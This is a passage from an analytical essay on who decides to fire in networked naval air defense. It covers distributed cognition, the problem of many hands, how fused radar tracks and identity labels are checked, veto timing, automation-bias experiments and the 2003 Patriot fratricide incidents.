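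More talk between ships might not solve this. Hutchins simulated groups with different communication patterns and found that more communication is not always better. Stanton and colleagues warn that making people share their whole view of a situation adds work and delay. People who hear a colleague's guess early may also stop checking for themselves, as may have happened aboard the Vincennes with the false report that the aircraft was descending.

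### Sharing the capacity to choose

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode defines agency as the capacity to decide and act, and argues that in modern forces it lies in how people and machines work together, not in either alone. How much agency people keep depends partly on whether the software only collects and organizes data, predicts what will happen, or recommends what to do.

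Bode and Hutchins are easy to confuse because both describe something as "distributed" between people and equipment. Hutchins is describing how a task gets done, while Bode is describing how the capacity to choose is shared and shifts. Suppose two destroyers have the same radars, rules and crew positions. On one, the tactical action officer has three minutes to consider a recommendation and a captain who welcomes questions. On the other, the officer has ten seconds and orders to follow the computer unless something is obviously wrong. A diagram of the information flow from the radar to the launch order would look the same for both ships, but Bode would put the first near the human end of the spectrum and the second near the machine end.

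Machines can end up with a larger part in the decision than anyone planned. Operators may accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. They may also have too much data to read and too little time to read it. Bode mentions air defense, where operators may have only seconds to authorize fire. The effects may also add up when many people use many connected systems, each of which has already narrowed the options for the next. Bode therefore wants armed forces to map who or what actually chooses at each point, and then to judge which arrangements they can accept. Leaving more to a machine may be tolerable when it processes data, but much less so when it nominates targets.

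Bode's account is more useful than Hutchins's for deciding whether an officer chose to fire, because it allows for degrees. It is also harder to apply, because the spectrum has no scale and the positions marked on it are only illustrations.

It is also unclear what the machine end means for a system like CEC. When the destroyer's officer has only ten seconds, he or she loses most of the choice, but the computer may not gain it, because it is applying a rule that a staff officer wrote. Bode accepts that a machine's design reflects its makers' choices. So an apparent shift from a person to a machine may be a shift from one person at a console to other people who finished their work a week earlier. In that case, the view that the team and its equipment decide together is close to the view that many people decide beforehand.

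### The problem of many hands

Suppose the imaginary carrier group's missile did hit an airliner with a broken transponder, killing the passengers. The staff had written a reasonable rule, the operator had entered it correctly, and the tactical action officer had relied on the label it produced. Each of them has a fair excuse, so it seems that no one is to blame.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Each contributor did too little, or knew too little, to deserve blame for the whole. Sometimes the only difficulty is finding out who did what, and good records help, as the data tapes did after the Vincennes shootdown. But records don't help when everyone knows what each person did and each act was reasonable on its own. The view that the team and its equipment decide together could make the problem worse, because it gives every team member a respectable way to blame the system.

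Blame can also fall on one person who had little control over the system that failed. Bode uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, who absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After a networked shot, the tactical action officer is the obvious person to blame, because everyone can see who gave the order, while finding out who drew the airway takes months.

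A defender of the fourth view can reply that a group may produce a decision while named people remain answerable for their parts of it, even if none of them caused the whole. The navigation team works this way. Nobody computes the position alone, but a wrong bearing can be traced to the sailor who took it, and a misplaced line to the sailor who drew it. Similarly, if the operator at the net control unit entered "15" instead of "5" for the width of an airway, the operator would answer for the typing error, whatever other people and computers then did with the number.

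This reply works when somebody did their part badly, but not when the fault lies in how the parts fit together. The carrier group's intelligence officer and staff officer each relied on the other's limit to protect airliners, and neither had the job of checking the two limits together. Partly for this reason, a navigation team has an evaluator who is responsible for whether the whole process is working.

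The Navy's rule that a captain's responsibility is absolute makes more sense on this view. It assigns any leftover responsibility to the captain, who then has a reason to look for gaps before an accident. On a network, though, some of the gaps lie between ships, where no captain has the authority to look. The air defense commander is better placed to find them, but only if the job includes testing how the group's rules work together.

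In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) argues that sharing an action with a machine need not reduce a person's moral burden. Alexander, a Navy officer, draws on the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated a chimpanzee and the stick it uses to knock down a banana as one "collective" that reaches the fruit. A person and an autonomous weapon might form a collective too. Alexander expects people in such a collective to feel morally responsible for what the weapon does, as an infantry company commander may feel responsible when a Marine out of sight breaks the laws of war.

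Feeling responsible doesn't make someone responsible, since decent people often blame themselves for accidents they couldn't have prevented. But Alexander adds that the company commander may sometimes also be legally responsible for something another person chose to do. Like the captain asleep during a collision, the commander answers for an act without having decided on it, so saying that a team decided need not excuse anyone.

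### Whether the view answers the question

If "who decided?" means "what process led to the launch?", this view gives a better answer than its rivals. It explains how several competent people can fail to correct a wrong label, and it suggests fixes, such as a clearer display or an evaluator. But people who ask the question after an airliner has been shot down usually also want to know whether anyone considered holding fire, and saying that the team decided doesn't tell them that.

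According to Blomberg, Hutchins means it literally when he says that the navigation team itself remembers, notices errors and even shows confirmation bias. Critics answer that what the sailors do and say to each other already explains everything the team does, so there is no need to treat the team as another thinker. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might count as a kind of agent if it computes with information that none of its members has in mind. The navigation team doesn't obviously pass this test, because at least one sailor reads or hears each number. A CEC network passes easily, because its processors exchange and weight measurements that no one aboard sees. But passing the test doesn't show that the network decides anything, since a pocket calculator, which makes no decisions, also works with numbers its owner never sees.

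It is also hard to say where the team ends. Hutchins draws the boundary of a system where the exchange of information within it drops off. Blomberg objects that the telephone between the bearing takers and the plotter carries very little information, so by this standard even the navigation team may not be a single system. In air defense, the processors on different ships exchange far more data with each other than any of them passes to the officer reading a screen. Hutchins's rule might therefore group the computers of the whole fleet into one system and leave out the crews, which would not fit the usual meaning of "team".

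The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Blomberg discusses, proposes that a team and its tools can produce knowledge together, but that the knowledge is in somebody's head. In the navigation team, that person is mainly the plotter, who understands what the crossing lines mean and can say where the ship is. This view fits Hutchins's evidence without treating the team as a mind.

It is less clear who corresponds to the plotter in a networked shot. The staff know why they wrote the rule but have never heard of this aircraft. The engineers ashore know how the network weights its radars. The tactical action officer knows that the symbol marks the aircraft as hostile, and can know that it is an enemy by trusting the network, as the surgeon trusts the pathologist, but only if the network is as reliable about identity as it is about position. If it isn't, the team could shoot down a real attacker without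 any member knowing that it was one.

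## Whether an operator can check a fused track

The dispute between those who say the captain decides to fire and those who say nobody really decides is partly factual. Both sides accept that an officer may fire on a track to which the ship's own radar contributed nothing, but they disagree about whether the officer could have found out that the track was wrong. Whether an officer can check a composite, or fused, track depends on what data the network combined and how much of it the console still shows.

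### How two radars give one position

Suppose two radars measure the distance to the same aircraft. One is typically off by 100 meters and the other by 50. A plain average would give the worse radar too much influence, so the computer weights each measurement by one over the square of its typical error. Here 1/100² is 0.0001 and 1/50² is 0.0004, a ratio of one to four, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If the worse radar reads 60,000 meters and the better one 60,100, the combined estimate is

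0.2 × 60,000 + 0.8 × 60,100 = 60,080 meters,

and its typical error is

√(0.2² × 100² + 0.8² × 50²) = √2,000 ≈ 45 meters.

The result is slightly more accurate than the better radar alone. CEC applies the same principle to direction and height as well as distance, and repeats the calculation as the aircraft moves.

The figure of 45 meters holds only if the two radars' errors are unrelated and both radars are tracking the same aircraft. A radar misaligned by a tenth of a degree places an aircraft 100 kilometers away about 175 meters to one side. This offset is the same in every measurement, so averaging more of them doesn't reduce it. If the radars are tracking two aircraft flying close together and the computer treats them as one, the formula gives a position in the empty space between them. In both cases the formula still gives an error of 45 meters, because it uses the errors engineers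 expected rather than the ones that occurred. CEC's processors therefore keep realigning the radars and run separate tests for tracks that are splitting or merging.

### Why a better position does not give an identity

Neither radar in the example identified whose aircraft it was. Cutting the error to 45 meters makes the aircraft easier to hit but doesn't help identify it.

CEC's identification rules draw on IFF replies, speed and location. A precise position makes the location evidence only slightly more useful. In the imaginary carrier group, the radars could measure the aircraft's six-mile distance from the airway almost exactly, but that wouldn't show whether an airliner might have a reason to be there. A missing IFF reply is also weak evidence, because it can have innocent causes that a more accurate radar can't rule out.

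Other evidence would help more, but it is also incomplete. The detailed radar profiles that Grant wanted to put on the network could help show an aircraft's type, but the type doesn't always reveal the owner, since both Iran and the US Navy flew F-14s in 1988. An aircraft's own radar signals were hard to match to a track. According to *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*, the Navy's standard shipboard receiver in 2002 could not measure a signal's direction accurately enough to do this in real time with high confidence. An officer might therefore know that an enemy radar was transmitting somewhere to the northeast, but not which of four symbols it belonged to.

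### Three ships and one label

How three ships came to label a track hostile determines whether their agreement should make an operator surer than one ship's label would.

Suppose that 20 percent of the unidentified tracks in an area are hostile, and that a crew or program labels 80 percent of the hostile tracks and 20 percent of the harmless ones "hostile". Out of 1,000 tracks, 200 are hostile, and 160 of those get the label, but so do 160 of the 800 harmless tracks. A track that has been labeled "hostile" once therefore has a 50 percent chance of being hostile.

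Suppose three crews assess each track independently, using different evidence. All three will call about 102 of the 200 hostile tracks hostile (200 × 0.8³), but only about 6 of the 800 harmless ones (800 × 0.2³). When all three call a track hostile, the chance that they are right is about 94 percent.

If three ships display the same assessment from the network, all three screens show "hostile," but the chance that the track is hostile is still 50 percent. An officer who mistakes the screens for three independent assessments will put that chance at 94 percent.

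Real fleets usually fall somewhere between these cases. If an airliner's transponder is broken, three crews might interrogate it separately and all be misled by the lack of a reply. Checking position can raise a similar problem. If the ship's own radar contributes to a composite track, an officer who compares the two is partly comparing the radar with itself.

Ships that all have an identical picture lose one way of catching errors. Suppose one crew mislabels a harmless aircraft. By the same figures, if two other crews judge it independently, there is a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of them disagrees, which gives somebody a reason to look again. If all three ships use the shared label, no such disagreement can arise.

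Disagreement also takes time to resolve, and a missile travels 300 meters every second. When one crew correctly labels an attacker, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one of the other two disagrees (1 − 0.8²). Engineers therefore have a reason to want every ship to have the same picture.

Disagreement helps only if somebody notices it. *Navy Interoperability*, an article from CNA, a research organization that works with the Navy, describes an imaginary jet that a destroyer, an Air Force radar plane and a fighter are all tracking. Each displays a different position, course or identity, one shows two aircraft, and none of the officers knows about the discrepancy. CNA calls the situation incredibly common. The crews of the Sides and the Vincennes also disagreed about Flight 655, and neither captain found out in time. So when every ship has the same picture, the fleet loses a safeguard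 that ships have often failed to use. The loss would be greater if someone had the job of comparing labels.

### What a ship loses by judging alone

A captain who distrusts the network and relies only on the ship's own radar may have worse evidence. Radars lose aircraft behind hills, in clutter and in jamming. When the echoes stop, the ship's computer "coasts" the track, moving the symbol along the last known course until the aircraft reappears. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers almost four kilometers in 15 seconds. If it turned sharply just as the radar lost it, it will reappear more than five kilometers from the symbol. The computer may then start a new track with no history, or attach the old number and label to another aircraft nearby.

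According to *The Cooperative Engagement Capability*, other units' measurements fill most such gaps. This helps with identity as well as position. The best evidence that an aircraft is friendly may be that it took off from the carrier an hour ago and that some radar has followed it ever since. If the track breaks, that evidence is lost. Fusion can preserve an identification that someone has already made, but a more accurate position can't identify an aircraft.

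The network can also help a crew see which airfield a plane left. When the Eisenhower carrier group took CEC to the Mediterranean in 1994 and 1995, a patrol plane extended the shared picture well inland, over rough terrain that blocked the ships' radars. In trials off Virginia in early 1994, testers jammed the ships' radars, partly with deceptive signals, amid busy East Coast air traffic. Because the ships were watching from different directions, the network kept tracking aircraft that the jamming hid from some of them, which gave captains more to check than a single jammed radar would have.

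Alexander's 2018 briefing for the Navy's program office lists earlier tracks and more time to react among the benefits. An officer who learns of an aircraft sooner has more time to find out whose it is. The briefing also promises "consistent identification". This helps if ships would otherwise waste time on errors in their data links, but the ships can all agree on an identification that is wrong.

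Sharing tracks also spreads false ones between ships. If each of ten ships produces one false track an hour from waves or rain, every crew on the network has ten to deal with instead of one. CEC's designers found that a false-track rate acceptable for one ship was often too high for a group, so they added more filtering.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

The best public evidence on how composite tracks perform at sea comes from the annual reports of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees the services' weapons tests. These reports leave more doubt about CEC than the Navy's favorable verdict of 2001 suggests.

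In February 2002, DOT&E also judged the shipboard version effective and suitable, but with reservations. The fiscal year 2004 edition of DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reports that the network produced "generally excellent tracking data". However, combining it with Link 11 and the newer Link 16 degraded the picture that operators saw, so a track could be good in the processor but worse by the time it reached an officer. DOT&E called it "prohibitively expensive" to correct the problems caused by older systems' designs. In the 2003 edition, DOT&E had seen no evidence that the Navy would soon show it had corrected most of the integration problems.

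Four years later the shipboard version was still effective and suitable overall, but DOT&E's 2008 edition reported continuing problems with tracking and engaging targets. DOT&E expected these problems to last until engineers finished a better system for working out which tracks belong to the same object. Testers also couldn't fully evaluate how the ships' combat systems worked together in that year's test, because the operators had limited skill with CEC.

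The worst public result came from tests in 2012 and 2013 of a new version for the E-2D, the carrier's current radar aircraft. DOT&E found this version "not operationally effective" and worse than the one it was replacing. Errors in aligning one unit's sensors with another's seriously degraded the network's ability to keep tracks identical across units. The number of dual tracks, in which one object appears as two, was "well in excess of historical results".

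A dual track can turn an error about position into one about identity. Suppose a friendly fighter shows up as two symbols and its IFF reply is attached to only one of them. The other looks like a silent aircraft flying beside a friend. An officer might fire at the silent symbol, and the missile would home on the friendly fighter because no other aircraft is there.

DOT&E reported that a newer shipboard version tested in February 2015 fell below the Navy's performance goals for track continuity, identification accuracy, interoperability, resistance to jamming and two measures of data distribution. The public report includes neither the goals nor the scores, so readers can't use it to replace the invented 80 and 20 percent above with real figures. DOT&E still expected this version to perform about as well as earlier ones.

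A year later DOT&E reported that under certain conditions some CEC messages did not reach every unit. This left the ships with "inconsistent tactical pictures", which could harm the calculations for firing a missile. Because such a disagreement arises when one ship is missing data, it is little like a second opinion. DOT&E's preliminary rating was again effective and suitable.

Since then, testers have had trouble completing tests. In June 2019 they left out four planned events in a test of the E-2D version, flew targets at the wrong altitudes and used the wrong IFF modes. DOT&E thought the Navy might have corrected some of the earlier deficiencies but could not judge whether the E-2D version was effective. In July 2023, according to DOT&E, problems with SM-6 missile supply and E-2D reliability prevented several events in a test with Aegis ships. That December a supporting unit's equipment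 failed, so DOT&E could not assess how the version aboard Zumwalt-class destroyers distributes data.

The most recent test took place in March 2025 aboard USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg. It included tracking exercises with the destroyer USS Mustin, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard the cruiser shortened the test. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) concludes that there is still not enough data to determine whether CEC is effective with the current Aegis system or aboard Zumwalt-class destroyers and Ford-class carriers. The Navy now expects to finish testing in fiscal year 2028, more than two decades after it declared CEC fully operational in 2005.

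The public evidence gives a captain better grounds to trust a composite track's position than its label. Testers praised the tracking data in 2001 and 2004, but the only public finding specifically about identification accuracy, in 2015, was that it fell below the goal. The lack of other public results doesn't mean that identification performs poorly, and DOT&E's classified reports may contain figures that would reassure a captain.

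### What the console shows

CEC is transparent to its operators in that they need not notice when a shot uses remote data. In the Pentagon's directive, transparency means nearly the opposite, that people can see into the system. CEC's designers provided some of that too.

*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes a display that operators can select at most stations. The display shows which sensors are contributing to a track, the track's history, and the rules in force. On the workstations in the 1994 trials, a trail of dots marked each track's past updates, with each dot colored by the unit that had supplied it. During the first engagement on remote data, a solid line joined the firing ship to the target and a dashed line joined the target to the ship providing most of the data. An officer looking at that screen could have told at once that another ship's radar was supporting the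 shot.

The identity symbols were less helpful. Most aircraft on the test display had the upper half of a rectangle, which meant "unknown assumed friendly". The drone had the same symbol with the letter E inside, which meant "unknown assumed enemy". The symbols differ by one letter and don't show how close the computer came to assigning the other one.

An officer could sometimes tell how close a track was to the limits for "assumed enemy" by comparing it with the rules. In the imaginary carrier group example, the aircraft was only one mile and 30 knots over those limits, so an officer who checked might decide to radio the aircraft first. If the officer saw only the symbol, they would treat the aircraft like one flying 40 miles from any airway at twice the speed.

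These features date from the 1990s, and the article describes what operators could open without reporting what they actually opened. It also reports that CEC needed no extra operator on any ship and reduced the existing operators' work. That helps in a busy room, but it also means the Navy added no one whose job was to question the composite track.

### What an officer has time to check

Officers can check the target, the source of the track, or the health of the system. The table gives rough estimates of what they could do in the 80 seconds they have against a sea-skimming missile and in the several minutes they might have against a more distant aircraft.

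| Check | Ways to do it | With 80 seconds | With several minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** whose aircraft is this? | Radio call, new IFF interrogation, flight schedule, a look from a fighter | One interrogation, perhaps one call | Most of these, if a fighter is near |
| **Source:** which sensors and rules produced the symbol? | CEC's display of sensors, history and rules | A glance, if the display is already open | Yes |
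| **System:** are the sensors, alignment and network working? | Test runs, comparison with aircraft whose position the crew knows | Only faults that already show | A quick comparison, but no full test |

An officer who checks a track's source can find that it depends on one distant radar, or that its number recently belonged to another aircraft, but not that an airliner's transponder is broken. Testing the system would not show that either, although Hew's condition requires that kind of check. The officer needs evidence about the aircraft itself, preferably evidence that was not used to produce the label. Interrogating the aircraft again with a faulty IFF set, a problem the Gettysburg had in 2024, may only repeat the error. A radio call uses different equipment, but an unanswered call proves little, since the crew of Flight 655, a civilian airliner, did not answer either.

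The most thorough check of the system happens after an exercise. For some exercises, CNA assembles as many as a dozen analysts and assigns one to each weapon system. Paul Symborski, who has studied data links there since 1984, usually stands beside the warfare commander and sometimes wears a headset, because recordings don't show what people thought they were seeing. Ashore, the analysts compare what each screen displayed with GPS data from the aircraft and trace any mismatch through the stored messages. Some fixes have reached the fleet within months. This method can't be used to check the track of an unknown aircraft approaching a ship, because it relies on position data collected from friendly planes after the exercise.

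Officers can find out where a fused track came from, and with a few minutes they can often test its label against something outside the network, so the claim that they can't check one is too broad. They have very little time against a sea-skimming missile, but they also need less, because no airliner flies at 300 meters a second just above the waves. The claim is closest to true for a friendly fighter returning to its carrier. It descends toward the ships at high speed, so a crew that has the wrong label may think the fighter's approach confirms it and believe they have only seconds left.

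## Whether time to veto amounts to a decision

An officer who can learn nothing more about an aircraft may still be able to stop the missile launch. People who think the captain decides usually consider this enough, because an officer who could have stopped the launch and didn't has accepted it. Those who think nobody decides reply that a veto means little if the officer has only three seconds to use it. Part of this disagreement is about how much time the officer has, which can be calculated.

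### How many seconds a crew has

For an antenna 20 meters above the water and a missile flying at 5 meters, the radar horizon is about 28 kilometers away. A missile traveling at 300 meters a second covers that distance in some 90 seconds. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the defending missile needs time to reach the attacker. Suppose the defending missile averages 900 meters a second and the captain wants to hit the attacker at least 5 kilometers away. The defending missile takes 5.6 seconds to fly that far, while the attacker covers 1.7 kilometers, so the ship must launch before the attacker is 6.7 kilometers away. That leaves about 70 seconds. If the crew wants five seconds to see whether the first shot missed and then a chance to fire again, the first launch has to come about 14 seconds sooner. The radar and computer also use some of this time to form a steady track.

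A radar aircraft circling over the ship at 7,600 meters has a horizon of about 370 kilometers, and the same missile needs some 20 minutes to cover that distance. This warning time is an upper limit, because a small missile may return too weak an echo to be detected that far away. The defending missile's range also limits how early the ship can shoot. If it can fly 150 kilometers, launching before the attacker is about 200 kilometers away is pointless, because the two missiles would meet beyond that range. The crew can therefore use the first nine minutes for checks without losing any useful firing time, and it then has about eleven minutes in which to fire.

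Moving the radar off the ship gives people far more time, but they can check less of the information themselves. The ship's own radar and IFF equipment can't reach a low-flying object beyond the horizon, so until the last 90 seconds of the 20 minutes, everything the crew knows about the missile comes from off the ship. A captain who insists on seeing it on the ship's own radar before firing has to wait until then, and gives up all the extra time.

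The tradeoff is less severe for aircraft that fly higher. The same antenna, mounted 20 meters above the water, can detect an airliner climbing through 3,000 meters from about 240 kilometers away. Unless hills, clutter or jamming interfere, the crew can usually use its own equipment to check the kind of target it would most regret hitting.

### What crews in the Red Sea had

Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and several crews have since described how long they had to respond. The shortest time comes from Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, who was describing anti-ship ballistic missiles, which fall toward a ship from high altitude instead of skimming the water. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes him as saying the whole process took "anywhere from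 nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

The crew of the British destroyer HMS Diamond had about two minutes from the detection of a launch, according to the BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*. On the night the article describes, the Houthis fired four ballistic missiles. The crew went to its highest alert for the first, tracked it, and stood down when it turned out not to be a direct threat.

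The two times are hard to compare, because Diamond's starts at the enemy's launch and Robertson didn't specify when Carney's starts. Both crews also faced an easier question than whether Flight 655 was hostile. A ballistic missile from Yemen is plainly hostile, so they only needed to know where it would come down, which a computer can calculate from its path.

Drones are slower but harder to identify. A serving officer quoted in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) said that drones "just act like airplanes", which may be friendly or hostile. Before Diamond shot down its ninth drone in January 2024, the team concluded that the drone was a threat. The decision to fire then fell to the air warfare officer, not the captain, according to the Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024). The Royal Navy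 (2025) later reported that each of the ship's engagements lasted seconds and followed many hours of watching the sky.

Crews also have to divide their time among targets. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz about a routine called "hook and look", in which the tactical action officer selects a new track and tries to identify it. A drone and a friendly jet may appear at the same range and bearing, and operators or radars sometimes mix them up, so trained sailors look and interrogate again. The former captain called this hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with fifteen, plus missiles and drones. An officer who spread 20 minutes evenly over fifteen tracks would have 80 seconds for each, so a crowded sky can use up all the extra time a distant radar provides.

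### Approving, vetoing and watching

Under command by negation, a carrier group's admiral steps in only to stop or change something. A subordinate reports an intention to do something "unless otherwise directed", and the superior's silence counts as consent.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Aegis with Patriot, the US Army's land-based air and missile defense system. In one Aegis setting, the computer identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must order each engagement. In another, called Auto-Special, the computer fires at anything that meets the crew's criteria unless someone halts it. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in the same way.

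An officer who must approve a shot and one who can only veto it may have the same information and the same number of seconds, but if they are too distracted or confused to act, the missile stays in its launcher in the first case and fires in the second. An officer who can only watch the engagement may lack the authority to stop it, or may have less time than it takes to read a symbol and react. A faster target can therefore leave an officer who has a veto able only to watch, even if nobody changes the system's settings.

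A superior's silence also means something different when the subordinate is a machine. If an admiral lets an air defense commander's plan go ahead, the commander has already assessed the situation, so a human has made a decision even if the admiral was asleep. If a tactical action officer lets Auto-Special fire, perhaps no one has considered that particular target.

Having time to veto amounts to a decision if the officer knows that a launch is coming and uses the time to consider whether it should happen. Doing nothing can be a decision, as when a doctor studies an X-ray and chooses not to operate. An officer who examines a track, concludes that it is an attacker and lets the computer fire has decided to fire. An officer who was looking at another screen has not, but both leave the same record of an engagement that nobody stopped. A spoken order is better evidence that someone decided, though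 people can also give orders by reflex.

### Whether people overrule a machine

Experiments give some idea of how often people reject bad advice from a machine. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes several that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands ran for the Canadian military. The experiments simulated an IFF system for foot soldiers, in which a device on the rifle sends a laser signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with aircraft, a missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy.

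The less often friends fail to answer, the more suspicious a soldier should be of a missing reply. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends. If 10 of the friends fail to reply, 50 of the 60 silent targets are enemies, or 83 percent. If 25 of the friends fail to reply, 67 percent are. The researchers calculated how ready to shoot a person should be at a given reliability and compared this with how ready the participants were.

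Participants had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was. They relied on it as much as they trusted it, and their trust often didn't match its real accuracy. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they relied on it more appropriately. In a follow-up, building the reliability into the identification symbol instead of displaying it separately also helped. A ship's display could show reliability the same way. Bryant gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

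*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides more recent evidence. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, they usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a source that the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, in nine countries and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

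When the AI was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These figures adjust for age, sex, skill in practice rounds, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets also responded more to how the researchers described the AI's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told it was thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't show that it does, and the surveys took place three years apart.

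The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This result is hard to interpret because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds would be expected to include it. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

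Even 8 percent may be too optimistic for a ship. The cadets formed their own opinion before they received the AI's, whereas a symbol on a ship's display is already labeled when it appears. The figure also excludes rounds in which an identifying feature was completely hidden. The researchers left those rounds out because nobody could check the advice in them, but they most resemble firing on a remote track.

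None of these experiments used a naval crew. The Navy's display tests of the 1990s did, but they measured whether teams noticed and responded to threats, not whether they overruled a machine that had made a mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two real shootdowns also help explain why people fail to stop a shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people in all. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) gives an account of both. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's research on its crews after the shootdowns.

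Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more clutter and more chance of misidentifying a friendly aircraft. Hawley's early research suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew too fast for people to manage each step, and the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect.

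In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. Commanders then apparently wanted another check before any further launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready again.

Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, which coordinated several firing units, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. Its missile flew toward the false track, switched on its seeker and detected the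 F/A-18.

On Hawley's account, nobody intended that launch when it happened. The director's order caused it, but the director had meant something else. The people who chose automatic mode intended the system to fire at ballistic missiles, but not at an American fighter. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged one.

Putting the launchers on standby was a reasonable attempt to require human approval again instead of only allowing a veto. It failed because the step that approved a shot was also a routine step in preparing for one, so a person could approve a launch without realizing it. A separate control used only to permit a launch might have prevented this.

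The director could still veto the engagement after the launch, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for failing to do so, saying there was enough evidence to stop the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The director had not meant to start an engagement, and had to notice that one was under way and realize it was a mistake before the missile arrived. The cease-fire order was also delayed in the Gettysburg incident of 2024.

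Hawley argues that people are generally poor at this kind of supervision. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and a long run of successes makes them check less. When something does go wrong, they first have to work out what the system is doing. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Diamond's captain told the BBC about a similar pattern.

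Requiring approval for every shot also creates a risk, because approval often comes too late to stop a ballistic missile. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, took away their authority to fire even in self-defense, so every launch needed its specific permission. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

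### Army and Navy habits

The Army and the Navy have similar automation but use it differently. In the CSET brief, Kahn and colleagues describe Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question, and after the shootdowns, critics faulted the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do it by hand even in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply.

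But the manual adds that if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Navy was therefore teaching sailors to doubt their equipment, but to treat a missing reply as proof of an enemy when time was short. Leaving the decision to people doesn't necessarily make a ship slower to fire. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the Vincennes crew overruled an Aegis system that had correctly shown the airliner climbing.

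The brief also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. This may refer to the Tornado, since Hawley writes that Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F/A-18. If so, neither the required approval in the Tornado's case nor the chance to veto in the F/A-18's case prevented the shootdown.

This comparison can't establish which service's approach is safer. It relies on a few incidents many years apart and on unclassified manuals, which describe what crews should do. It also appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, so it doesn't cover that incident.

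### The case against requiring a human for every shot

A ship defending itself at such speeds may not need a separate human decision for each shot. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that some systems work worse with a person in the process, and gives ship self-defense as a possible example. In such cases, it is hard to justify involving a person on grounds of safety. The Pentagon's directive reflects a similar concern by exempting supervised defenses of crewed ships from senior review. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley also thinks that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who tried to control every shot could be overwhelmed.

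An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a computer is about to fire at 1,000 targets during a war, some of them friendly aircraft and the rest missiles, and an officer must approve each shot. The officer catches half of the mistakes but, through delay or doubt, loses 2 percent of the good shots. If 10 of the targets are friendly, the officer saves 5 aircraft and lets about 20 missiles through. If 100 are friendly, the officer saves 50 aircraft and lets 18 missiles through. If one mistaken shot does as much harm as one missed missile, requiring approval is worthwhile once friendly aircraft make up more than about 4 percent of the targets. That threshold would be higher if a missile could sink a carrier and lower if there were a second layer of defense.

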